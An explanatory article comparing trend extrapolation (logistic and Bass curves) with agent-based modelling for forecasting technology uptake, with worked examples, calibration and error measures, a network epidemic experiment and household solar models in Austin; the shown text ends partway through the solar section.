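# Trend extrapolation and agent-based modelling as ways to forecast AI's effects on society

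## The two methods and how a forecast is tested

Technology forecasting means estimating how widely and quickly a technology will spread and how its spread will affect society. Governments use these estimates to set subsidies and plan power stations, and manufacturers use them to decide how many factories to build. Forecasters now publish similar estimates for artificial intelligence (AI), including how many people and firms will use it, how much electricity its data centres will consume and how many jobs it will change.

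Two common methods are aggregate trend extrapolation and agent-based modelling. In the first, the forecaster fits a curve to the past values of a total, such as the number of users or the installed capacity of solar panels, and extends the curve. An agent-based model is a computer program that simulates many individual decision-makers (people, households or firms), each with its own traits and rules, and adds up their actions. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls curve-based models top-down and agent-based models bottom-up.

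Uptake is simpler to forecast than a side effect because it is a count, while a side effect needs at least one more step. The electricity a new appliance uses, for example, is the number of owners multiplied by the use per owner, so a forecaster who overestimates both by 20% overestimates electricity use by 44%. Other side effects depend on who adopts and on what they do at the same moment. A traffic jam forms when drivers happen to be on one road at the same hour, and Bonabeau (2002) points out in *Agent-Based Modeling* that it can travel in the opposite direction to the cars that cause it. Multiplying the number of drivers by an average trip will not predict a jam. Effects on jobs are similarly hard to forecast, since one firm that saves labour on a task may cut staff while its neighbour takes on more work.

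### Extending a curve

The simplest curve is exponential growth, in which a total rises by the same proportion every year:

S(t) = S₀ × (1 + g)^t

S₀ is the starting total, g the yearly growth rate and t the number of years. A total that grows 40% a year doubles about every two years, and the formula puts no limit on how long this continues.

The logistic curve, which the mathematician Pierre Verhulst devised in 1838 for populations that run short of resources, has a stop:

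S(t) = m / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Here m is the ceiling, the level at which the forecaster assumes that uptake stops growing. While S is small, it grows at a rate of almost b a year, and the rate then falls in proportion to the remaining gap between S and m. The inflection point, t₀, is when yearly additions peak and growth begins to slow. The logistic curve assumes that this happens at exactly half the ceiling. On the Gompertz curve, a related curve from the study of human mortality, it happens at about 37%. So if yearly additions peak when a product has 50 million users, a logistic curve implies a ceiling of 100 million and a Gompertz curve a ceiling of 136 million.

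Neither formula contains a person's reason for adopting. The Bass model contains two, in a very reduced form. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), tested it on eleven kinds of household goods and used it for a long-range forecast of colour television sales. Bass assumed that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. With one update a year, the model reads:

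new adopters = (p + q × S/m) × (m − S)

S is the number who have adopted so far, m is the market size and m − S is the number still to come. The parameter p is a constant pull, from advertising for instance, that works on everyone who has not yet adopted. The parameter q measures imitation, and its effect grows with the share of the market that already owns the product. Take p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and a market of 100 people:

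| Year | Adopters at start | Chance of adopting this year | Still to adopt | New adopters | Adopters at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.030 | 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.041 | 97.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.057 | 93.0 | 5.3 | 12.3 |

The values of p and q are averages from 213 applications, reported in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990). Additions grow at first because imitation strengthens, and later fall because few people remain to be persuaded. If q is zero, the S-shape disappears and additions shrink from the start. If p is zero, the continuous form of the model becomes the logistic curve, and adoption can't start unless somebody already owns the product.

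That continuous form, in which imitation acts at every instant instead of once a year, has an exact solution:

S(t) = m × (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

With the same three parameters, the continuous version gives about 3.6, 8.5 and 15 adopters after one, two and three years. By the third year the two versions differ by more than a fifth, so a forecaster who estimates p and q with one and predicts with the other introduces an error even if the market follows the model exactly. In the continuous version, new adoptions peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch. Here that is 6.2 years, when 46% of the market has adopted.

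Fitting the model means finding the p, q and m that best reproduce the sales record. Bass used regression to relate each period's sales to the cumulative total and its square. The usual method now is nonlinear least squares, in which a computer searches for the curve closest to the data. Both methods estimate the market size, m, from the same few data points as p and q, and the estimate shifts as new years of data are added, as Van den Bulte and Lilien showed in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*.

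The Bass model is simple because it treats all potential adopters as alike and equally in touch with one another, and its original version leaves out prices and subsidies. Bass and two co-authors added a term for price changes in 1994, but Zhang and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion*, observe that such terms mostly apply to the market as a whole and ignore differences between buyers.

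### Building an agent-based model

Differences between households can change a forecast. Suppose half the households in a town would recover the cost of solar panels through lower electricity bills in 5 years. The other half, who have shadier roofs or smaller bills, would take 15 years. Each household buys panels if it would recover the cost in under 8 years. The average payback time is 10 years, so a model of the average household predicts that no one buys. A model of each household predicts that half of them buy.

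If the government pays 30% of the cost, the average payback time falls to 7 years, and the average-household model's forecast changes from no households adopting to all of them adopting. The household model's forecast stays the same, because the 15-year payback time falls only to 10.5 years, which is still too long. Researchers use the term "adopter heterogeneity" for differences between potential adopters in income, costs, attitudes or contacts.

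The arithmetic so far gives an end point but no dates, and an agent-based model adds them. Its agents are the 1,000 households. Each one's trait is its payback time, which a modeller would normally take from property records, bills or a survey, and the decision rule is the 8-year limit. To spread decisions over time, each household has a 10% chance each year of considering solar panels, perhaps because the roof needs work. The program then produces about 50 buyers in the first year and 45 in the second.

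Each household also has ten acquaintances, picked at random from the town, and each acquaintance who owns panels adds one year to the payback time the household will accept. This is a peer effect, the influence of other people's adoption on one's own decision. A household with a 15-year payback time now buys once eight of its ten acquaintances have done so. Few households reach that point, and the town settles at about 55% adoption. If the slower half's payback time is 14.5 years instead of 15, however, seven acquaintances are enough. Each new buyer then pushes others over their limits, and practically the whole town adopts. If the slower households know only one another, nobody in that half ever buys, and adoption stays at 50%. The numbers are invented, but models with thresholds regularly produce jumps like this, which is why modellers take care over who knows whom.

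Published models differ mainly in the rule agents use to decide and the network that connects them. The simplest rules are based on imitation. In one model that Langrené and colleagues describe, people adopt once more than 15% of their personal network has. Other rules combine several motives. In a model of rooftop solar in Italy, which Zhang and Vorobeychik review, a household invests when a weighted sum of its scores for payback time, environmental benefit, income and its contacts' adoption passes a threshold. For the network, some modellers use a grid of neighbours and others a "small world", a grid in which a few links run to distant agents. *The role of geography in the complex diffusion of innovations* used real links between a sample of 300,000 users of an online social network. Elbracht (2025), in *Agent-based Simulation of Innovation Diffusion*, has published a program that combines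 identical or differing agents with a simple or realistic network, so that a user can see the effect of each choice.

Laciana, Rovere and Podestá (2012) give a fully specified example in *Exploring associations between micro-level models of innovation diffusion and emerging macro-level adoption*. They placed 40,000 agents on a 200 by 200 grid. Each agent gives equal weight to the product's perceived advantage and to the balance between neighbours who have adopted and neighbours who have not, and it adopts permanently if the sum is positive. With a perceived advantage of 0.6, an agent adopts once more than a fifth of its neighbours have, so one adopter among four neighbours is enough. They then introduced 1,000 innovators, 2.5% of the population, who adopt unprompted. The total number of adopters closely followed Bass curves, although no agent's rule uses that total. Replacing some local links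 with distant ones raised the q of the matching Bass curve.

Chance affects several parts of such a model, such as who considers buying this year and who knows whom. In the town of 1,000 households, one run may show 43 buyers in the first year and the next run 58. Modellers therefore run the program many times and report the average and the spread. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) repeats the standard advice against judging a model from a single run, and adds that simulations in which language models play the agents have further sources of variation, such as the wording of the prompt, the persona and the choice of language model.

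### Methods in between

Many forecasts fall somewhere between fitting a curve to a total and simulating a population. Bonabeau defines agent-based modelling so broadly that even a set of differential equations counts if each equation describes one unit of the system. Almost any model more detailed than a single curve would qualify under that definition, and comparing the two methods would have little point. Under a stricter and more useful definition, an agent-based model simulates individual decision-makers one at a time, each with its own rule, and usually lets them influence one another. Four other kinds of model do not meet this definition.

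Statistical models of household choice come closest. Souyris, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, estimate the probability that each household in and around Austin, Texas, installs solar panels in a given quarter. The probability depends on the financial return, the number of nearby homes with panels and what the household expects to gain by waiting. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of installations. The model accounts for differences between households and the influence of neighbours, but it is not a full agent-based model. Souyris and colleagues place agent-based work in a separate stream of research, in which modellers typically write down rules of thumb based on behavioural theory. Their own approach assumes that households weigh the present against the future, and infers their preferences from purchase records.

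Simulations of whole countries give each country its own uptake curve, often with some randomness, so Denmark and India can start at different times and grow at different speeds. But they don't model the individual buyers who choose solar panels, or any of the differences within each country, so they are not full agent-based models either.

Equipment inventories appear mostly in forecasts of electricity use. The analyst counts the machines and multiplies by the electricity each one uses. For example, a million servers that each draw 500 watts around the clock use about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year. Even an extremely detailed inventory, with dozens of machine types and their replacement cycles, is not an agent-based model if it doesn't represent anyone making decisions.

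Equation-based models of the economy solve for totals such as output, wages and employment. In the simplest kind, a technology that cuts costs by a quarter on tasks that make up 4% of the economy raises productivity by about 1%. Larger versions distinguish industries and types of worker, but they are not agent-based models either, because their equations describe groups rather than individual firms or workers acting on their own.

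### Calibrating and testing

Before any of these models can forecast, a modeller has to calibrate it, which means adjusting its parameters until the output matches observed data. According to *Generalized Machine Learning for Fast Calibration of Agent-Based Epidemic Models* (2025), the adjustable parts of an agent-based model include the agents' attributes, their decision rules and their surroundings. There is usually no workable formula for how probable the observed data are under a given setting, so the modeller runs the program, compares the output with the data, changes a parameter and runs it again. Traditional calibration takes hundreds or thousands of runs. *Agent-Based Transport Model Calibration via Online Stochastic Batch Optimization* (2026) describes a way to calibrate a traffic model called MATSim in a single run.

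A model can match past data with the wrong settings, because different settings can produce the same totals. Suppose 100 households in the example town have installed panels after two years. The model reproduces this if 500 households have a 5-year payback time and each considers buying with a probability of 10.6% a year. It also does so if there are only 250 such households and the probability is 22.5%. Leaving the peer effect aside, adoption would stop at 500 households with the first settings and 250 with the second. Zhang and Vorobeychik call fitting to totals macro-calibration and warn that it invites overfitting, in which a model closely reproduces the data it was fitted to but predicts new data badly. They recommend calibrating on individual records where those exist. In the town, a survey of 50 roofs and electricity bills would show which settings are closer to the truth.

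An out-of-sample test checks for overfitting by comparing a forecast with data that the modeller did not use to build the model. For forecasts, the relevant data lie in the future, so the modeller must either wait for them or run a hindcast. In a hindcast, the modeller forecasts from an earlier date, using only data up to that date, and compares the result with what happened next. Zhang and Vorobeychik, who call this forward validation, reviewed 43 studies that had applied agent-based models to real data. They found that few had tested their forecasts on later data at both the household and the aggregate level. Many had tested the model on the same data used to calibrate it, or had offered no numerical test. A later solar study, *Information interventions can increase technology adoption through information network restructuring*, also criticises models that have not been checked against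 real-world data.

A hindcast is still a weaker test than a forecast published before the outcome. Someone who builds a model in 2020 using only data up to 2010 already knows how the decade went, and that knowledge can influence the choice of variables or the shape of the curve.

The usual score for a numerical forecast is the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, thought it perhaps the most widely used measure that does not depend on units:

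MAPE = (100/n) × the sum over n periods of |actual − forecast| / |actual|

Suppose the Bass forecast is 3.0, 7.0 and 12.3 adopters and the actual numbers are 4, 8 and 10. The errors are 25%, 12.5% and 23% of the actual numbers, and their mean, the MAPE, is about 20%.

Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, list the defects of mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). It is undefined when an actual value is zero and becomes enormous when one is close to zero, which is a problem for new technologies because their numbers start at zero. It also treats high and low forecasts unequally. For a quantity that cannot be negative, a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100%, while one that is ten times too high misses by 900%. The error also depends heavily on which total the forecaster chooses. If a country has 1,000 solar roofs, and a forecaster expects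 50 more next year but 100 appear, the error is under 5% on the cumulative total and 50% on the additions. A low MAPE on a cumulative total may therefore mostly reflect the roofs that already existed.

A forecast's score should be compared with the scores of other methods. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends testing a method against reasonable alternatives, in the situations where people will use it. Hyndman and Koehler propose dividing a forecast's average error by that of a naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. If an elaborate simulation is no more accurate than the naive forecast, or than a Bass curve that takes an afternoon to fit, it is not worth the extra work for forecasting.

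### Forecasts and what-if questions

The agent-based model may still have been useful for answering what-if questions. A forecast of a total estimates what will happen if things go on roughly as they have, whereas a what-if question is about what would happen under a policy or condition that differs from the one in the data, such as the subsidy ending in June or electricity prices doubling.

A fitted curve is poorly suited to such questions because its parameters summarise how people behaved under the old conditions, and that behaviour may change along with the conditions. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who set it out in 1976. Suppose a town has paid a solar rebate throughout the years in the record. The fitted p and q then already include the rebate's effect, which cannot be separated in the data from the effects of advertising or imitation. Souyris and colleagues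 add that buyers look ahead. When a rebate is about to expire, households rush to install before the deadline, and a record of years without a deadline would not show this rush.

A model of households can at least represent the change. In the example town, removing a subsidy lengthens each payback time by a known amount, and the program then rechecks whether each household's payback time is within its 8-year limit. The forecast depends on that limit being accurate. If the modeller obtained it by macro-calibration during the subsidy years, or if people grow more cautious when the government withdraws its support, the Lucas critique applies to the simulation as well. The household model still offers a rule that outsiders can question and check with a survey.

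What-if answers are also much harder to test, because a hindcast can test a model only against what happened. Bonabeau describes TRANSIMS, a simulation of individual travellers from the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which compared two road projects for part of the Dallas–Fort Worth area. To the modellers' surprise, improving local main roads in the simulation gave more dependable travel times than adding lanes to the freeway. A city that builds one project cannot observe what the other would have done. Direct evidence comes only when conditions change after the calibration date, or when researchers change them on purpose, as Gillingham and Bollinger did in a randomised trial of group pricing for solar panels (published in 2021). Low hindcast error under an unchanged policy is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate under a new one, and a model that forecasts next year's total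 no better than a Bass curve may still be the better guide to whether the subsidy should end.

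## When the two methods agree and when they part

A modeller can rewrite the Bass model as an agent-based model without changing its forecast. Suppose S of the m people in a market have adopted, and each of the others adopts at a rate of p + q × S/m a year. Adding up these rates over the remaining m − S people gives the Bass formula. Langrené and colleagues describe a version that Niu published in 2002, in which each purchase happens at a random moment, and report Niu's result that its path converges to the Bass curve as the market grows. Simulating people one at a time therefore adds nothing to a forecast of total adoption when the market is very large and its members are identical and equally in touch with one another.

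Real markets don't meet these conditions. Buyers differ, each knows only a few of the others, and early adopters are so few that luck affects the pace. A researcher can find out how much this matters by relaxing the conditions one at a time and comparing the results.

### A controlled experiment

Rahmandad and Sterman (2007), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, did this for a contagious disease, which spreads by contact much as word of mouth does. Their aggregate model uses equations to move people between four groups: susceptible, infected without symptoms, infected with symptoms, and recovered or dead. The number of new cases a day is the number of risky contacts contagious people make, multiplied by the share of the population still susceptible. With the chosen settings, each early case infects 4.125 others on average, a number epidemiologists call R₀,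 which is roughly the same for smallpox or SARS.

The agent-based version applies the same settings to 200 separate people, two of whom start out as carriers. Rahmandad and Sterman connected them in five ways. In the fully connected network anyone can meet anyone, as the equations assume. In the other four, each person has ten links on average:

- In the random network, chance decides who knows whom.
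- In the scale-free network, a few hubs have very many links.
- In the ring lattice, people stand in a circle and meet only the five neighbours on either side.
- The small world is a ring lattice in which 5% of the links run to distant people.

They ran each network with identical people and again with people who differed in how sociable they were, keeping the average number of contacts the same. The table gives the averages over 1,000 runs of each of the ten combinations.

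| Model | Ever infected, identical people | Ever infected, differing people | Day of peak, identical people | Day of peak, differing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate equations | 98% | – | 48 | – |
| Fully connected | 97% | 90% | 50 | 45 |
| Random | 92% | 86% | 53 | 50 |
| Scale-free | 92% | 80% | 61 | 44 |
| Small world | 92% | 83% | 87 | 84 |
| Ring lattice | 65% | 51% | 84 | 75 |

The fully connected network with identical people almost matches the equations. The gap widens as people's contacts overlap more, because a contagious person in a tight cluster keeps meeting people who have already caught the disease. Differences in sociability bring the peak forward in every network and lower the final number of cases. Sociable people catch the disease early and pass it on quickly, but they also recover or die early, and those who remain have fewer contacts.

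The lower total may not carry over to a new product, because adopters in the Bass model, unlike patients with a disease, go on influencing others forever, so everyone in the market eventually buys. The faster start is more likely to carry over. Rahmandad and Sterman left models of adoption to later work.

Chance often mattered more than the choice of model. In the scale-free network with differing people, the outbreak peaked on average on day 44, with 24% of the population ill. In the equations, it peaked on day 48, with 27% ill. Across the 1,000 runs, however, the middle 95% of peaks fell between day 4 and day 75. The equations' peak date lay inside the 95% range in all ten combinations and their peak size in six, but their total number of cases in only three. A hospital planner could therefore have used either model to predict the date of the peak, but the choice of model would have mattered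 for the total number of cases. In 2% to 7% of runs, the disease died out before it reached a tenth of the population, which can't happen in the equations when R₀ is above 1.

In the fully connected network, the standard deviation of the peak date was about 12 days with either 50 or 800 people, so a larger population did not make the timing more certain. Each outbreak began with two people, and chance in the first few infections determined when it peaked. Chance matters less for a product that starts with thousands of buyers, so this uncertainty should matter more to a start-up than to a national energy planner.

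An aggregate model and an agent-based model can disagree because of their settings rather than their methods. Rahmandad and Sterman describe a 2002 dispute over how to respond to a smallpox attack. A team using equations recommended vaccinating a whole city, while a team using agents preferred to vaccinate only patients' contacts. When the first team ran its equations with the second team's settings, including a population of 2,000 instead of 10 million, it closely reproduced the agent-based results.

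### A good fit with the wrong parameters

Rahmandad and Sterman gave their equations the true contact rates, but forecasters seldom know these and in practice fit the model to the totals as they come in. To imitate this, Rahmandad and Sterman took 200 runs from each combination, treated each run as the real world and refitted the equations to it. The median R², where 1 is a perfect fit, was at least 0.985 in all ten combinations. The equations could reproduce the totals even from the ring lattice, the network that least resembles their assumption that anyone can meet anyone.

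The fitted parameters were wrong, though. The true R₀ was 4.125. The refitted equations gave a median of 4.21 for identical people in the fully connected network, 2.27 for differing people in the scale-free network and 1.35 for differing people in the ring lattice. The reason lies in a formula that ties R₀ to F, the share of the population that the disease finally reaches:

R₀ = −ln(1 − F) / F

If the disease reaches half the population, the formula gives a reproduction number of 1.39, whatever the true rate of contact. The equations don't account for people who keep meeting the same neighbours, so they can reproduce an outbreak that stalls for that reason only if the disease is made less infectious.

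This does no harm while conditions stay the same. To see what happens when they change, Rahmandad and Sterman added the same quarantine to the simulated populations and the refitted equations. As the number of cases rose from 2 to 10, contacts fell to 15% of their normal level. The table shows the average share of people ever infected in the networks whose members differ from one another.

| Network | No quarantine, simulation | No quarantine, refitted equations | Quarantine, simulation | Quarantine, refitted equations |
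|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 90% | 91% | 25% | 11% |
| Random | 86% | 86% | 20% | 8% |
| Scale-free | 80% | 78% | 25% | 6% |
| Small world | 83% | 83% | 12% | 8% |
| Ring lattice | 51% | 50% | 10% | 5% |

Without the quarantine, the refitted equations came within two percentage points of the simulation in every network. With the quarantine, they predicted too few cases in every network, by a factor of four in the scale-free one. In the simulation, the most sociable people catch the disease before the quarantine takes hold. The refitted equations contain no such people, and their R₀ is already too low, so their predicted outbreak collapses too easily. The original equations, with the true parameters and no fitting, predicted 19% and came closer than the refitted ones in three of the five networks. Rahmandad and Sterman did not separate the error caused by the networks from the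 error caused by chance variation in the individual runs to which they fitted the equations.

Such errors can change a decision. In the scale-free network, the quarantine spared 75% of the population if people were identical and 59% if they differed. A government that would impose the quarantine only if it spared at least two-thirds of the population would do so in the first case but not the second. Still, the quarantine's effect was far larger than most of the gaps between models, and Rahmandad and Sterman conclude that leaving out an important feedback can do more damage than leaving out individual differences. By the same reasoning, a simple curve that allows for falling prices may forecast a product better than a detailed simulation that holds prices fixed.

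### Policies hidden in the curve

In the quarantine test, the equations at least received the correct cut in contacts. A curve fitted to sales often has no term for policy at all, so the Lucas critique applies to it in full. The price version of the Bass model shows how large the error can be. That version multiplies the adoption rate by a factor x, which depends on price changes and other influences on the market:

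adoption rate = (p + q × S/m) × x

Suppose a rebate has kept x at 1.5 for as long as there are records, and that p and q would be 0.02 and 0.253 without it. A forecaster who fits the ordinary Bass model will find p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, and the fit will be perfect. More data from the rebate years would not reveal the mistake, because sales in those years depend only on 1.5p and 1.5q. If the government ends the rebate after three years, when 15% of the market has adopted, the fitted curve predicts that another 7.4% of the market will adopt per year, but the actual rate drops to 4.9%. Sales then rise again, but they peak about 1.6 years later than forecast, at 7.4% of the market a year instead of 11.1%.

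The forecaster could separate the rebate's effect from the other influences if the rebate had changed during the period, or if some towns had never had one. An agent-based model calibrated on the same totals needs the same kind of evidence.

### Why an early S-curve does not reveal its ceiling

Even if no policy changes, a fitted curve may fail because early data contain almost no information about where growth will stop. On a logistic curve, the ceiling barely affects growth while uptake is low. For example, suppose two products both start at 1% of households with a growth constant, b, of 0.5 a year, but one will level off at 20% and the other at 80%. After three years, they stand at 3.8% and 4.3%. A survey of 1,000 households that finds 4% ownership has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish them. After ten years, they stand at 17.7% and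 52.2%, whereas a forecast that assumed exponential growth would have given 148%.

In practice the forecaster doesn't know b either and has to estimate it from the same data. This makes the problem worse, since a slightly lower growth constant can hide a much higher ceiling:

| Years | Ceiling 20%, growth constant 0.5 | Ceiling 80%, growth constant 0.5 | Ceiling 80%, growth constant 0.459 |
|---|---|---|---|
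| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.60% | 1.64% | 1.57% |
| 2 | 2.50% | 2.66% | 2.46% |
| 3 | 3.82% | 4.29% | 3.82% |
| 10 | 17.7% | 52.2% | 44.4% |

For three years, the curves in the second and last columns are never more than 0.05 percentage points apart. Growth slows visibly only near the inflection point, which the first product reaches after 5.9 years and the second after 8.7. Zhang and Vorobeychik cite an argument by Chandrasekaran and Tellis that the Bass model needs data from around the time adoption takes off, and that a forecast is much less useful once those data exist. This problem is common in practice. It affects hindcasts of the world's solar capacity, and Souyris and colleagues blame it for the Bass model's poor forecasts of rooftop solar in Austin, where the data covered too early a period to show an S-shape.

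The errors also tend to run in one direction. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) observed that the estimated market size often lies close to the last recorded total. They fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations and added later data step by step. On average, when the recorded total rose by 10%, the estimated market size rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%. They found drifts of about the same size in artificial sales data generated from the Bass model itself, for which the model was correct by construction. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated market size can be 20% too low, p 20% too low and q 30% too high.

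Errors of that size in the earlier market of 100 people, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, produce a forecast that looks right for years. The biased curve peaks after 5.8 years at 10.9 new adopters a year and the true one after 6.2 years at 11.1, but the biased curve ends at 80 adopters instead of 100. The bias grows when the data are noisy, the data points are few and the market is still far from its ceiling, all of which are usual for a new technology. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to the model for six innovations, the estimates drifted more.

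The forecaster therefore needs evidence about the ceiling from outside the curve. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026), which applies the Bass model to insurance, lists three ways to forecast before a product launches. The forecaster can ask managers for their judgement, borrow parameters from similar products, or use Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible parameter values and narrow it as data arrive. *Wind of change for agent decisions and innovation diffusion* (Sáenz-Royo, Hermoso and Chiclana, 2025) cites a review by Massiani and Gohs that found that forecasts with borrowed parameters vary widely and have a doubtful basis.

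A model of households can supply some of the missing evidence. In the example town, the payback times and the eight-year limit imply, before anyone has bought, that at most half the households will buy. The forecaster can check the payback times and the limit without waiting for adoption to slow.

### Comparisons on real data

Few researchers have compared agent-based forecasts with fitted curves on real data. One large comparison, Xiao and Han's *Forecasting new product diffusion with agent-based models* (2016), used 317 series showing the spread of consumer durables. Their simulation kept the Bass model's parameters p, q and m but placed the agents on a network of who influences whom. Because this network is not observed, they used a statistical classifier to infer its type from the shape of the adoption curve. They made forecasts using the inferred network, a simple average over the candidate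 networks, and a weighted average. These network-based methods beat four classical equation models in both short-term and long-term forecasts.

This is good evidence that network-based simulation can improve on a standard curve using only totals, but weaker evidence that the simulation found the real network. When Xiao and Han tried the classifier on simulated data with known networks, it did well in most cases but poorly when the candidate networks were similar. Rahmandad and Sterman's experiment suggests why, since one set of equations could closely match the totals from all five of their networks. Averaging may also explain part of the gain, because combining several forecasts often improves accuracy whatever models produced them. The CoMSES catalogue of computational models lists no code for Xiao and Han's simulation, so anyone who wanted to test this would have to rebuild it.

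Swinerd and McNaught (2015), in *Comparing a simulation model with various analytic models of the international diffusion*, met the same limit at a larger scale. They simulated the spread of nine technologies between countries, with each country as a single agent, and compared the predicted order of adoption with the real one. Letting countries influence one another improved the match. But the results did not differ significantly between the four kinds of influence they tried, so they could not tell from the data which kind had operated.

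The broader record favours simple methods. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons from 32 papers. The simple method was about as accurate as the complex one, or more accurate, in 84% of them. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods made errors 27% larger on average. Green and Armstrong repeatedly asked colleagues for evidence that complexity improves accuracy under some conditions, but found no paper whose results supported this on balance. They call their estimate crude because the papers define simplicity differently, and they do not claim that their review was complete.

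It is less clear how far this counts against agent-based models. Of the 97 comparisons, 62 concerned extrapolation, so much of the evidence compares one way of extending a series with another, such as neural networks with exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight. Green and Armstrong also define a method as simple if the people who use the forecast can understand and explain it, however many variables it has. The model of the example town, with its payback limit and ten acquaintances per household, might well pass that test. A model with hundreds of interacting parameters would probably fail, and so might one whose agents are played by language models, because their reasons for adopting are hard to trace. *Too Human to Model* (2025), a critique of simulations with language-model agents, makes a similar case for the plain Bass model, arguing that its strength is having only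 two core parameters.

Green and Armstrong recommend splitting a problem into parts, forecasting each part and combining the results, which they count as simplification even though it adds detail. This works best when different forces drive the parts and there is reliable information about each. In a traffic accident study they cite, separate models for urban and other roads were more accurate in 76% to 85% of 63 comparisons, depending on the measure. Splitting may not help when there is little data on each part. This suggests that agent-based models, which split a market into very many parts, similarly need good data on how those parts differ.

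*Is there a golden rule?* (2015), published in the same journal issue, argues that no single method of extrapolation suits every forecasting problem. It responds to a related article by Armstrong, Green and a co-author.

The agent-based literature has little evidence comparable to Green and Armstrong's 97 comparisons. Of the 43 studies that Zhang and Vorobeychik reviewed, only two compared different modelling methods. One of these, on travel choices in a Dutch city, got such different results from different versions of its model that the researchers did not go on to test it. Studies that did test their models on later data tended to forecast only a short way ahead. A model of water-saving technology in the Spanish city of Valladolid was calibrated on one quarter of 2006 and tested on the next two. A model of purchases in a phone app used 60 days of data to forecast 30. Neither test shows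 how such a model would do over ten years, when the ceiling matters most. Modellers often say they lack new data to test against, but Zhang and Vorobeychik reply that anyone with a long enough record can set aside its last years for testing.

Some modellers think that accuracy on past totals is the wrong standard. Sáenz-Royo and colleagues argue that the Bass model and the logistic curve can only explain a product's spread after the fact, because both need a sales history, and that neither allows for failure, because adoption always rises to the ceiling. In their agent-based model, buyers compare the new technology with the one they already use and sometimes misjudge it, so a good product can fail and a poor one can spread. The model is meant to give a probability of success before launch, based on the product's quality, the buyers' abilities and the network between them. To test such probabilities,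 a researcher would need a large set of launches that includes failures, which rarely leave a sales curve long enough to fit.

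## Household-level forecasts of rooftop solar in Austin and San Diego

Rooftop solar is one of the few products for which researchers have tested household models and a Bass curve against the same sales. The data are unusually good because rebate offices record each system and its date, and property records describe the homes with and without one. A modeller can also calculate what panels would cost and save on each roof.

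Souyris and colleagues used such records from Austin, Texas, where the city-owned utility, Austin Energy, serves about 170,000 single-family homes. Between 2004 and 2013, 2,724 households installed panels. The researchers scored every home on its value, size, tree cover and sunlight, and kept the 42,384 with a positive score as potential buyers. This caps adoption at about a quarter of the homes before the model forecasts anything, whereas a Bass curve's ceiling has to be estimated from past sales. By 2013, 21.4% of the potential buyers with homes worth more than $300,000 had installed panels, against 2.8% of those with cheaper homes.

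### Install now or wait

An Austin household with panels receives credits on its electricity bill for about 20 years. During most of the study period, the utility also paid a rebate and the federal government returned 30% of the remaining cost as a tax credit. Suppose panels cost $6 a watt and the rebate is $2. The household pays 70% of the other $4, or $2.80 a watt, which comes to $14,000 for a 5-kilowatt system. Subtracting this from the future bill credits, discounted to today's money, gives the net present value (NPV) of the purchase. The model then adds up the appeal of buying:

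appeal = ρ + α × NPV + γ × h + ξ + ε

The term h is the number of systems already installed within a mile. The constant ρ is the same for everyone and strongly negative. The term ξ is a household's lasting inclination towards solar, which the researchers cannot observe, and ε is a random influence that changes every quarter. The weight on money, α, differs between homes worth more than $300,000 and those worth less. The weight on neighbours, γ, differs between urban, suburban and rural areas.

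With no solar neighbours and no financial gain, a household has about a 0.1% chance of buying a system in a given quarter. Dividing γ by α expresses the effect of nearby systems in dollars. For a suburban household in a home worth less than $300,000, one more system within a mile adds as much appeal as about $170 of extra net present value. The figure is about $125 in urban areas and $420 in rural ones, where installations are rarer.

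A household may not buy even when the appeal is positive, because it can wait another quarter. Waiting postpones the savings and risks losing the rebate, but prices may fall and more neighbours may install panels. The model's households expect the price after subsidies to fall by 1.6% a quarter and the number of systems nearby to grow by about 7%. They value a benefit a year away 5% less than the same benefit today, and they buy when the value of buying now exceeds the expected value of waiting.

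### A test over five quarters

Souyris and colleagues fitted this model and four competing models to 33 quarters of data, from the start of 2004 to March 2012, and used each to predict the next five quarters. The errors below are for new adopters in each quarter, a harsher measure than the error on the running total.

| Model | MAPE | Average miss per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Household model, fully forward-looking | 15.6% | 32 adopters |
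| Individual hazard model | 21.8% | 41 adopters |
| Household model, partly forward-looking | 26.4% | 48 adopters |
| Household model, short-sighted | 43.4% | 78 adopters |
| Bass model | 47.2% | 106 adopters |

The short-sighted model has the same households, prices and neighbours as the best one, but its households look only at the current quarter and never consider waiting. Despite its added detail, its error was less than four percentage points lower than the Bass model's. In the partly forward-looking model, households anticipate future prices but assume that no more neighbours will install panels, which reduced the error to 26.4%. Having households also anticipate their neighbours' installations reduced it to 15.6%.

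A model can also forecast fairly well without forward-looking households. The hazard model, which the researchers adapted from an earlier solar study, came second even though it doesn't explicitly include the decision to wait. It uses the financial return, nearby installations, the features of the house, the postcode and a flexible effect of time to estimate the chance that a household without panels installs them in a given quarter.

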